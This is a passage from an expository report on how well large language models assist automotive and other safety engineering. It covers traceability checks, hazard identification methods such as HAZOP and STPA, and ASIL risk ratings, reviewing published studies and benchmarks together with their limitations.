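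Huang and colleagues' results suggest that accepting "high-confidence" links automatically is risky. Without a filter, the tool proposed 67 true links and 292 false ones. When they kept only the links for which the model stated a confidence of 1.00, the highest possible, 49 true and 96 false links remained. The filter removed two-thirds of the false links, but about two-thirds of the remaining links were still false.

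Niu and colleagues obtained much better precision on a narrower task. The requirements in their project concern diagnostic trouble codes, which a car stores when it detects a fault. A stakeholder requirement might say that the car must set a code if a particular message stops arriving, and a system requirement lists the messages to monitor. Before using the LLM, Niu and colleagues applied three simple rules: both requirements must concern the same type of fault, both must set the code or both must clear it, and they must share a message. These rules cut the candidates to 1,919 pairs. The LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed 502 missing links, and people confirmed 85.5% of them.

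All 73 wrong proposals had the same cause. Each stakeholder requirement names a precondition, such as the vehicle being switched on, and the LLM mistook a message in the precondition for the message that the car had to monitor. Engineers can write a rule against this pattern once they know about it, but until then any of these false links could hide a message that no system requirement covers. Nobody checked the pairs that the LLM rejected, so the study gives no recall for missing links.

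### Missing links

A requirement with no link to any test is the easiest gap to find, even without AI. In NASA's traceability matrix, a table with requirements on one side and tests on the other, it appears as an empty cell. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) describes an ordinary program that searches a project's files for requirement numbers and creates a link wherever a test mentions one. If a requirement calls for a test and no test mentions it, the program records the result as "inconclusive".

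Such a program gives the same answer every time, and engineers can read its rules. But it depends on people writing the right requirement number in the right place. It also searches comments, so a passing mention of a requirement could produce a link. It does not check whether a linked test covers anything relevant.

When the numbers are missing, as can happen in documents from a supplier or an old project, an LLM can suggest which test belongs to which requirement. After an engineer confirms or rejects the suggestions, the ordinary program can list the requirements that still have no test.

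### Links to evidence that does not support the claim

A link between two requirements does not prove that one satisfies the other. In one project that Hippargi and colleagues describe, a system requirement was that users could configure the retry after an open circuit and the retry after a short circuit independently. The linked software requirements provided a single setting for both. The software could have passed every test of those software requirements and still not met the system requirement.

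ChatGPT-4o identified the problem when the researchers showed it the requirements and asked whether the software side was detailed enough. This was easier than a reviewer's task, because somebody had already reported the fault and the researchers gave the model the right texts. In a broader trial on the parking sensor requirements, they compared its comments on link quality with the pooled findings of five experts. Precision was 0.96 and recall 0.71, so nearly all of its warnings were justified, but it missed almost three in ten of the problems the experts had found.

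Niu and colleagues tested the same ability on their 2,132 existing links. For each link, the program gave the LLM three similar links that people had confirmed as valid and three they had rejected. With these examples, the LLM caught 93% of the invalid links. An older model, Claude 2, reached 91% accuracy without examples but caught only 2% of the invalid links, because it accepted almost every link.

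The examples came from the same project and often had nearly the same wording. When the researchers withheld examples with the same type of wording, the share of invalid links that the LLM caught fell to 75%, and to 68% for requirements about lost messages. Results on a new project, with its own way of writing requirements, would probably be closer to these figures until its engineers had checked enough links to use as examples.

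Niu and colleagues also classified the links by text similarity alone, and this simpler method proved useful as a check on the LLM. It made 292 errors to the LLM's 24, but the two methods never misclassified the same link. Engineers who reviewed only the 316 links on which the methods disagreed, about 15% of the total, would have seen every error. This is a best case, because the researchers already knew the correct answers when they chose the similarity threshold.

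Tests are harder to judge than requirements, since an engineer must work out what a series of commands and measurements does. For their master's thesis at Volvo Cars, *Leveraging AI for Automated Requirement to Test Alignment in Automotive Embedded Systems*, Sjölander and Svantesson (2026) built a tool that rates each line of a test against the linked requirement. In one of their illustrations, the system must respond within 100 milliseconds, but the test waits 150 milliseconds before checking, so a system that responds after 140 milliseconds would pass.

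One study planted faults in the tests from 46 matching pairs of requirements and tests, then checked whether a tool using the small model GPT-5.4 nano detected them. A fault counted as detected if the tool rated the altered line worse than the original. The tool detected up to 64% of swapped signals, but only 36 to 45% of subtle changes such as a slightly different expected value. These figures may be too high, because a line could also receive a worse rating by chance, and a drop from "valid" to "neutral" counted as a detection although an engineer might not notice it.

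Eight practitioners then looked for planted faults, four with the tool and four without. Those with the tool reported less effort and frustration on average, though the groups were too small to establish a difference. Several were unsure how far to trust the output. One said they would have to read the test carefully or ask its owner to know whether a result was correct.

An LLM can therefore flag a link as suspect, and the flag is often worth following up. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the link is sound. Di Miscio and Saracino apply the same caution to their own reviewer, which NVIDIA must not use as the sole evidence that requirements are adequate.

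### Hazards nobody wrote down

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it arrived at Mars. The probable explanation is that sensors in the legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and shut the engines down too early. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), such signals were known, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the system could withstand them.

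A link check would have found nothing wrong here, because it compares the entries in one document with those in another, and both documents lacked this entry. Every existing requirement could have been correctly linked to a thorough test, leaving no empty cell in the matrix.

The motor controller could fail in the same way. If nobody questions the assumption that other vehicle systems send correct torque requests, no requirement will cover incorrect requests, and the project can still report that it has tested 100% of its written requirements.

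Gangopadhyay and colleagues accept this limit in their proposal for medical devices. They aim to improve hazard coverage and make the remaining uncertainty visible rather than prove that a list is complete. Engineers can use AI to search for unlisted hazards, but that search starts from the device and its use, and better links between existing documents do not replace it.

### Who decides that a gap is closed

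Accepting a proposed link is the quickest way to fill an empty cell in a traceability matrix, but also the riskiest, because when a requirement has no real test, every link proposed for it is false. A project under deadline pressure could reach 100% coverage in an afternoon without running any new tests. The tool that proposes links should therefore not be allowed to mark a gap as closed.

A named engineer who understands the requirement and has read the test should decide on any missing or doubtful link. That engineer should record why the test is sufficient, because a bare "yes" gives a later reviewer nothing to check. In the framework by Gangopadhyay and colleagues, AI output likewise remains a candidate until an expert has inspected the source evidence and recorded a decision with reasons.

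Requirements that trace to a hazard need a stricter rule. NASA's *SWE-192* requires the project manager to verify them by test, so a persuasive argument that the code looks correct is not enough. Someone independent of the test's writer should confirm the result, because the writer is likely to assume the test does what they intended. For orphans, NASA has the project team and assurance staff decide together whether the extra code or design element is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement.

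When somebody discovers an undocumented hazard, it needs a requirement and a test. The people responsible for the hazard analysis must also rate the new risk and find out which earlier decisions assumed the hazard was absent. In the motor controller, they would have to reopen the assumption about torque requests, which an engineer who maintains links has no authority to do.

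## Finding hazards

To find a hazard that no document mentions, engineers have to start from the system and ask what it could do wrong. They use structured methods because the results of unaided brainstorming depend heavily on the participants' experience and attention.

### Four ways to search

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is common in process plants. A team divides the plant into sections and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and pressure. For each deviation, the team discusses its possible causes and consequences. Becker and colleagues used a similar method when they applied "more than intended" to the functions of the motor controller.

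In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. For example, if the pedal sensor sticks at a high reading, the powertrain module calculates more torque than the driver wants.

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a tree for unrequested torque, one branch might require both a wrong sensor reading and the failure of the check that should have caught it. On another branch, a forged torque command might be enough by itself.

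Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous commands. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), engineers originally developed the older methods to predict accidents caused by isolated component failures, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which every component works correctly but their interaction is unsafe. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They then ask whether harm could follow if a controller does not give a command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too briefly. They call each case that could lead to harm an unsafe control action. Becker and colleagues used STPA to examine the motor controller's 13 commands.

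### What the LLM receives and returns

Guide words turn easily into questions for an LLM. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, devised a format for doing this with STPA. The analyst first describes the system in four parts, which for a simplified motor controller might read:

- Elements: a pedal sensor, a powertrain module, an inverter controller and a motor.
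- Relationships: The pedal sensor sends the pedal position to the powertrain module. The powertrain module sends a torque command to the inverter controller. The inverter controller drives the motor to match the command.
- Assumptions: Other vehicle systems send correct torque requests.
- Dangerous event: The motor produces torque that nobody requested.

The analyst then asks one question for each combination of command, guide phrase and dangerous event, such as "Could the powertrain module applying the torque command too long result in torque that nobody requested?" With 13 commands, six guide phrases and seven hazards, the full motor controller would need 546 questions. The answers in this table are invented but typical of what an LLM returns.

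| Guide phrase | LLM's answer (illustrative) | What the engineer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Applied too long | Yes. If the driver releases the pedal and the module keeps sending the last command, the car continues to accelerate. | A good candidate. The engineer must find out how long the inverter controller will act on an old command. |
| Provided | Yes. A short circuit in the pedal sensor could look like a pressed pedal. | Also good, if the sensor's design allows it. |
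| Too late | No. A late command only makes the car respond slowly. | Wrong. A delayed command may arrive after the driver has released the pedal. |
| Not provided | No. Without a command, the motor produces no torque. | Unsupported. The description does not cover what the inverter controller does when the signal is lost. |

None of the answers mentions a wrong request from the cruise control, because the analyst's assumption excludes it. Diemert and Weber also ended their description with "There are no more dangerous events". In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT brought up dangers they had not listed, such as the water in their example system freezing. The sentence made the answers easier to compare, but it also made the LLM less likely to suggest new hazards. In this format, the LLM is mostly used to find causes of hazards that somebody has already named.

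In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) gave the LLM a wider task at Volvo Cars. Their program takes only a description of a vehicle function and produces a table of hazardous events. GPT-4 lists malfunctions, invents 20 road layouts, combines the two into detailed scenarios, judges how severe the harm would be and writes safety goals. The run takes less than a day, and the team calls the result a "version zero" for engineers to correct. Finally, GPT-4 sorts the events into four groups and picks the five most representative from each. This makes the table readable, but an unusual hazard is unlikely to be representative, so this step may remove the events an engineer is least likely to think of.

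Nouri and colleagues tested the program on an automatic evasive manoeuvre because it has little public documentation. They suspected that LLMs in earlier studies had seen analyses of more familiar functions during training. This concern could also apply to the motor controller, because Becker and colleagues' study is public. An LLM that lists the study's seven hazards may be repeating them rather than analysing the system.

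### Early results with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber put 78 questions about three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT as it was in January 2023. They classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Their best-known finding is that 64% of the answers contained some useful text, but only 35% of the words were useful, and 59% of the answers contained an error.

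The answers got worse as the system became more complex. Incorrect words made up 11% of the text for the simplest heater and 36% for the most complex one, which was still only a tank with valves and a heat exchanger. ChatGPT wrote in one answer that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although water flowing in can cool it. Still, Diemert and Weber found that checking even a wrong explanation often led them to insights of their own.

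Other researchers found similar problems. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) applied STPA to automatic emergency braking and other systems. It found ChatGPT inadequate on its own, but possibly better than experts when people guided it closely. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) reportedly found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 generated. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each was used on its own. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, had heard of teams already using ChatGPT for STPA on safety-critical systems, but could not find careful studies of its strengths and limitations.

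These results are out of date as a measure of the models, but they still show reviewers what to look for, such as confident explanations that get the physics wrong.

### HAZOP without an expert

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini fill in whole HAZOP worksheets without a human analyst. They gave each model the same prompt and the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments, then compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts.

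All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which roughly 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates.

The two results are compatible because a wrong row can be worded almost like a right one. For example, "Closing the outlet valve lowers the pressure upstream" shares nearly all its words with the correct statement that the pressure rises. A buyer who sees only the similarity score could therefore badly misjudge such a tool. Most of the safeguards that the models proposed were procedures for people to follow, which are of little help if the operator is busy or mistaken.

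*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a workflow that fills about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. A worksheet from the cheapest model cost about one cent. Most of the remaining work is review, and an expert who spent two minutes on each row would need almost seven hours to check 200 rows. Few industrial worksheets are available for comparison, so Liang and Sin compare workflows with one another and ask experts for their opinion.

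Results can also change from one run to the next. *AI in HAZOP*, an article from the consultancy Synergen OG, summarises *From hallucinations to hazards*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Safety Science*. In a pilot with three runs, the scores for identifying hazards shifted and the reasoning about causes was poor and unpredictable, even where the rate of successful responses was stable. A company can therefore learn little about the next run from one good result.

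Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium keep experts in the process. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used multi-step prompts with worked examples to analyse a portable water production system. System experts then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared LLM hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. It concluded that LLMs can help with documentation and traceability but should not replace the engineers' expertise.

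### Narrowing the task

Many developers now break the analysis into small steps and review each one. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes its tool for doing this in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*. An engineer supplies a short description of the system, and the LLM turns it into a list of what the system should do. The engineer corrects this list before the LLM proposes hazards under standard categories. The engineer then removes duplicates and irrelevant entries, and the tool suggests risk ratings.

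The conference abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports a test of a structured LLM workflow on a small manufacturing case. The workflow, which also retrieved safety knowledge from documents, produced a better hazard list than an ordinary LLM and took experts less time than a traditional workshop. However, the list was less complete than what experts found without it. A company that replaced its workshop with this workflow would save time but miss some hazards, without knowing which ones.

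*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary program control over the structure of an STPA. The LLM proposes the hazards and a diagram of controllers and commands. The program then creates four slots for each command, one per type of unsafe control action. The LLM must fill every slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

For the 13 commands in the motor controller study, this would create 52 slots. Becker and colleagues recorded 95 unsafe control actions for those commands, partly because the same command can be dangerous in several situations. A full grid could therefore hold little more than half of what the human analysts found. The program also creates slots only for commands in the LLM's diagram, so if the LLM leaves out the cruise control, there will be no slots for it.

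Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The longer lists may contain more errors or repetition. But all the models filled every slot in the grid, and a fourfold difference in their counts makes it hard to treat a full grid as a sign of thoroughness. The number of entries usually changed little when the team repeated the runs. This is compatible with the unstable results in *From hallucinations to hazards*, because two lists of the same length can differ in quality.

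Detailed rules in the prompt did help. The team wrote 20 requests that were likely to provoke faults, such as an invented citation or a missing type of unsafe control action. With 21 specific rules in the prompt, the share of fully acceptable responses rose from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

Another way to reduce omissions is to put the same query to an LLM several times independently and merge the answers. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a method that does this and reports that omissions fell rapidly when the method was applied to STPA. Because the method builds its answers from one document, repetition is unlikely to recover a hazard whose causes the document leaves out.

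Engineers can at least make a tool report such gaps. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes rules for LLMs that help analyse mistakes by plant operators. Without them, an LLM may treat a procedure as containing a step that was not in its input. Under the rules, each stage of the analysis has required inputs, and the tool must stop and request any that are missing. The paper also recommends test cases with a document deliberately removed, where the only right answer is that something is missing. Engineers could test a tool for the motor controller in this way by leaving out what the inverter controller does when it loses the signal, and an answer like the last one in the table above would fail.

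Hildebrandt's proposal has a worked example but no measured results. Most of the figures from the other studies come from GPT-4o and models of similar age. The newest model named in these studies is Claude Opus 4.8, which Tetteh and colleagues used only to analyse two AI tools, their own and a code-review assistant. On their own tool, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight safety principles that the researchers had derived for such tools, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together recovered three. Newer models would therefore probably find more valid hazards than the four models Lee and colleagues tested, but someone would have to repeat that test to learn how many more. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark based on real industrial HARAs, covers both formulating hazardous events and rating risk.

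### Why a good list is not a complete list

An expert can judge whether each hazard on a list is real, but that doesn't show whether the list is missing any. Recall for traceability links has a definite value because an engineer with unlimited time could read all ten million pairs in the illustrative project and count the true ones. Hazards have no finite set of candidates to check this way.

In a small study, *Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment*, Lawani, Hare and colleagues (2026) asked 25 postgraduate students and ChatGPT to identify the hazards in a construction task. The students identified 21 types of hazard and ChatGPT identified 20, so either list would have looked reasonable alone. But the combined list had 30 types, of which ChatGPT had missed 10 and the students 9.

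Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the total number of hazards:

estimated total = (found by students × found by ChatGPT) / found by both

= (21 × 20) / 11 ≈ 38

The students found 11 of ChatGPT's 20 hazards, or 55%. If they found the same share of all hazards, their 21 would be 55% of a total of about 38. About eight hazards would then be missing from both lists.

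This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. But people rarely write about hazards they rarely notice, so an LLM trained on their writing is likely to miss those hazards too. The problem is worse with two LLMs trained on much the same text. If each listed 20 hazards and they shared 19, the formula would give a total of 21, and the search would appear almost finished even if both models had missed the same hazards.

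Even counting the hazards that two lists share can be hard. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between models because the models had used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared words and still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a comparison of meanings.

Combinations of failures make the search larger. Central Connecticut State University course notes on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* say that almost all accidents result from combinations of malfunctions, and that anticipating every combination is probably impossible. The 132 malfunctions that Becker and colleagues identified in the motor controller form 8,646 pairs, and placing each pair in all 69 driving situations would give almost 600,000 cases. An LLM could write about every case, but most cases would be harmless or absurd, and engineers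 would still need a way to find the few that matter.

One way to choose is to prefer combinations that resemble past events. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, do this with NASA's database of voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. In one version of their tool, an algorithm searches for plausible sets of causes and an LLM turns them into a story. The plausibility score for a set of p causes is:

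plausibility = sum, for k = 1 to p, of (combinations of k causes with a precedent / all combinations of k causes)

A combination has a precedent if it has occurred at least once with the same outcome. If icing and a communication breakdown have each led to an emergency landing, and have also done so together, the score is 2/2 + 1/1 = 2. If one of the two causes has never appeared in the database, the score is 1/2 + 0/1 = 0.5.

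This is a sensible way to find overlooked combinations of known problems, and each scenario links to similar reports that an analyst can read. But the method gives low scores to causes without a precedent. The LLM must also choose causes from fixed lists, and any other value counts as an error. Mascia and colleagues say that "novel" means a new combination, not a previously unknown type of failure.

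Benchmarks have a related limit because somebody has to write the answer key. Lee and colleagues used an expert worksheet, so if a model reports a real hazard that the experts missed, it counts as a mistake unless somebody looks into it. A benchmark score can therefore show that a tool misses known hazards, but not that it finds unknown ones.

Tests on past accidents would avoid this problem, since the missing hazard is now known. An engineer could give an LLM the design documents for the Mars Polar Lander and check whether it mentions false signals from the legs. But the explanation of that loss has been public for decades and is probably in the training data, so a correct answer would prove little. The best evidence comes from accidents and near misses in use, which happen too late to inform the decision to release the product. Years without an accident are only partly reassuring, because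 a rare combination of conditions may not have occurred yet.

### Who ends the search

An LLM can propose candidate hazards at low risk, as long as engineers review them. Engineers lose some time rejecting false candidates, but a good one may prevent an accident. The LLM can also work through the guide words, merge duplicates and suggest driving situations that the team has not considered. Engineers should do part of the search before they see the LLM's list, since it may narrow what they look for.

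Entries that rule out a danger need more care than entries that propose one. In Tetteh and colleagues' trial, DeepSeek-V3's answers for eight slots were cut off, and the program recorded them as "not applicable". An engineer can discover this in the program's log, but someone who read only the finished grid might conclude that the LLM had considered those eight cases and found no danger.

No output from the LLM can establish that the search for hazards was sufficient. A named engineer has to decide when to stop, and must be able to explain why the methods, operating situations and people involved were adequate for this product. The record should list the assumptions behind the search, so that the team reopens it if one of them changes. If the team stopped because a final LLM run produced no new hazards, the record should name the model and include the description the team gave it.

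## Rating risk and deciding what is acceptable

After listing the hazards, engineers grade each one in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). ISO 26262 calls this grade the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers label a hazard QM, for quality management, if the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough to handle it.

### Three ratings and a lookup table

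For each driving situation, analysts rate the hazard on three scales. Becker and colleagues took these descriptions from the standard.

| Scale | Question | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | How badly would the crash injure people? | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E) | How likely is the car to be in this situation? | E0: incredible | E4: high probability |
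| Controllability (C) | Could the driver or others avoid the harm by reacting in time? | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

A lookup table turns the three ratings into a grade. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the grade depends only on the sum of their digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose the motor controller produces unrequested torque while the car is approaching a queue of traffic on a wet road. The analysts agree that somebody could die (S3) and that cars are in this situation fairly often (E3), so the grade depends on how easily they think the driver could stop in time. If they think most drivers could not, they choose C3, the digits add up to 9, and the grade is ASIL C, which requires engineers to inspect the design formally. If they think the driver could easily brake, they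 choose C1, the total is 7, and the grade is ASIL A, for which an informal walkthrough may be enough.

A hazard takes the strictest grade it receives in any situation. Becker and colleagues gave uncontrolled propulsion a D because of fast driving in heavy traffic, which they rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability. The C3 applies to rear-wheel-drive cars. For front-wheel drive they chose C2, which would lower the grade for that situation from D to C.

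Analysts can also change a grade by describing the situation differently. Fast driving in heavy traffic takes up more than 10% of average driving time, so it is rated E4. Fast driving in heavy traffic, in the rain, at night, while overtaking is much rarer and might be E2, which would lower the grade from D to B. If analysts replaced the broad situation with a dozen narrow ones, perhaps none would reach D, although drivers would be in as much danger as before. An LLM that writes very detailed scenarios, like the one Nouri and colleagues used at Volvo Cars, could lower grades this way without anyone intending it.

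An ordinary program can add the three ratings without error, so AI is only of interest for proposing them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool called LASAR that proposes all three ratings to the engineer and gives reasons for them. Safety engineers found it useful in a small case study, but that does not show that its ratings are correct.

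### Nine models on 3,000 industrial cases

*SAFARI*, published in September 2026, is the first large test of such ratings. Its 3,000 cases come from real HARA workshops at car companies, with identifying details removed. All concern unintended drive force or torque, the hazard at the top of the motor controller's list. Each case specifies the road, weather, visibility, speeds, positions and other road users. Certified safety engineers supplied the reference answers.

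The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of these cases. They prompted each model in two ways. The few-shot prompt contained brief instructions and three solved cases retrieved from the rest of the data. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same three cases and asked the model to write out its causal reasoning before answering. The models rated severity, exposure and controllability, and a program looked up the ASIL from those ratings.

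The main measure is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each grade. F1 combines precision and recall, and averaging it this way makes a rare grade count as much as a common one. Suppose 700 of 1,000 hazards are QM and 100 each are A, B and C. A program that always answers "QM" is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three grades, so its macro-F1 is only 0.21.

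GPT-5.5 with the few-shot prompt had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, and chose the same grade as the experts in 41.5% of cases. The researchers also wrote a simple program for comparison. For severity, it assigns S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and otherwise uses the difference in speed. For controllability, it assigns C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is closer than the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The table compares the program's macro-F1 with the best LLM result among the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

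| Rating | Best LLM | Simple program | LLM combinations that scored below the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The best LLMs beat the program on every rating, so the task requires more than a few crude rules. But a company that picked a model and prompt without testing them could easily get worse controllability ratings than those from a program an engineer could write in an afternoon.

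### Downgrades to QM

A rating that is too high wastes money, and somebody will probably complain about the cost. A wrong QM rating is more dangerous because the hazard then gets no safety goal or safety requirements. A traceability check will not reveal the mistake, since there is no requirement to trace.

With the few-shot prompt, the nine models together gave QM to 14.9% of the hazards that the experts had graded A, B or C. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share was 41.0%. For hazards the experts had graded ASIL C, the highest grade in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

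In the *SAFARI* test, asking models for written reasoning before the answer made most ratings worse, although it helped eight of the nine models estimate how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. This is a problem for tools that show their reasons, because engineers want the reasoning so that they can check the rating. *SAFARI* does not establish why the ratings got worse, and other ways of asking for reasons might do less harm.

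Accuracy alone would not have shown this problem. The most accurate combination in the test was Qwen3.5-122B with the chain-of-thought prompt, which matched the experts' grade in 53.3% of cases, up from 23.7% with the few-shot prompt. But the experts' grades are skewed towards QM, so a model can improve its accuracy by answering "QM" more often. A buyer should therefore ask for the rate of wrong downgrades as well as the accuracy.

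### Hazard descriptions that sound plausible

*SAFARI* concludes that models often write plausible hazard narratives but are weak at rating risk. The narrative scores only partly support the first claim. Another LLM compared each description with the experts' version, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. With the few-shot prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.97 for naming the people at risk and 0.63 for the physical consequences, but only 0.20 for the chain of events that leads to the crash. No model scored higher than 0.20 for the chain of events.

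The low score may be partly unfair. In one published example, the experts wrote that the car produces drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and rear-ends the vehicle in front. It left out the distance, which affects whether the driver can stop. But the published summary of the scenario does not mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail it was not given. The LLM judge seems sound, since its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

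### A pedestrian 33 metres away

In another published error, a car is travelling at 40 km/h and slowing near a junction when the fault occurs, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts chose S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model's severity and exposure ratings were the same, but it rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D. *SAFARI* attributes the error to the model focusing on how bad the collision would be and giving too little weight to the distance available for braking.

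The rating depends on how quickly the driver brakes. In a rough calculation with invented values, the fault accelerates the car at 2 metres per second squared until the driver brakes, and the brakes then slow it at 7. A driver who brakes after one second stops in about 24 metres, well short of the pedestrian, but one who takes two seconds would need about 43 metres and hit the pedestrian. The experts' C1 is reasonable for the first driver, especially as somebody who is already slowing down may have a foot on the brake, while the model's C3 looks more accurate for the second.

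Becker and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 bases controllability on average drivers, or the majority of them, without defining what such drivers can do. They also found less data for rating controllability than for rating severity or exposure. Crash databases can support severity ratings, and recordings of everyday driving could support exposure ratings, but the researchers knew of no public statistics on controllability.

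### Experts disagree too

A defender of AI ratings could reply that human ratings are not a gold standard either. There is good evidence for this, including the study by Becker and colleagues, in which analysts disagreed about exposure and controllability. The team gave uncontrolled propulsion a D, but none of the 3,000 cases in *SAFARI* has that grade, although they all concern much the same malfunction. Different cars and situations may explain this, but analysts' differing habits may well have contributed.

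In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce this variation by giving experts rules for choosing the ratings. The ratings varied less, but experts could still interpret an incomplete or badly explained rule in different ways. In *Agonising Over ASILS*, Ellims and Monkhouse describe struggling to rate controllability for an electric motor built into a car's wheel. They argue that engineers put too much emphasis on the ASIL when the aim is a safe system.

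These problems make the benchmark's reference answers less reliable, but they are not enough to explain the models' poor results. Two engineers reviewed each case in *SAFARI* and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest, whereas GPT-5.5's grade differed from the final one in 58.5% of cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reviewers had trained together and were checking existing answers, and people agree more easily when they check an answer than when they produce their own. A fairer test would give a second team of engineers the same cases without the answers and score them the same way as the models. Until someone runs that test, nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.261 and a perfect score a human team would close.

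Disagreement among experts can also be useful. Becker and colleagues marked the two hazards whose grades were in dispute, so a carmaker that uses their study knows where it needs better data. A single rating from an LLM doesn't show whether the grade is open to dispute. An engineer could run the model several times, or use several models, to see how much the ratings vary, but agreement between similar models proves little, as with hazard lists.

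### Better models

The models will probably improve. OpenAI and Google have already released successors to the ones in the test, and the test included no Anthropic model. A company could also give an LLM more to work from than three solved cases, such as its own rating guide, crash statistics and results from a driving simulator. The test covered one type of malfunction, so even the same models might do better or worse on brakes or steering.

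The case for human judgement should not rest on a score of 0.261, because a model might reach 0.9 next year. That model would reproduce these engineers' ratings very well, including any mistakes they share. To show that the ratings were right, somebody would have to compare them with what happens on the road or in a simulator.

Better evidence could settle how often cars are in a given situation, what injuries a crash at a given speed causes and what share of drivers would brake in time. These are questions of fact, and if an AI system answers them more accurately than a workshop of engineers, the engineers should use its answers. But even if everyone agrees that 93% of drivers would avoid the pedestrian, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough, given that the other 7% may include many older or inexperienced drivers.

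The lookup table contains a similar choice. It gives a hazard with S3, E3 and C3 the same grade as one with S2, E4 and C3, so a rarer situation in which people may die counts the same as a more common one in which they are badly hurt but will probably survive. People on the standards committee made that trade-off, and crash statistics can't show whether they were right.

### From a grade to an accepted risk

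Even after a company has developed its product to the right ASIL, someone must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulators have explained this kind of decision in unusual detail for workplaces and nuclear sites, and a carmaker faces the same choices.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three regions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except in special circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that people regard them as trivial in daily life. Between the two are tolerable risks, which people put up with for benefits such as employment or electricity, as long as somebody keeps the risks under control.

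"Tolerable" is a weaker rating than "acceptable". The Ministry of Defence (2013) explains that society will take an acceptable risk as it is, while a tolerable one must be kept under review and reduced further when possible. A manager who signs for a tolerable risk therefore also takes on the work of reducing it.

HSE suggests limits for the risk of death to one person in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000, the risk is unacceptable for most workers.
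- Above 1 in 10,000, it is unacceptable for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes it.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable for both groups.

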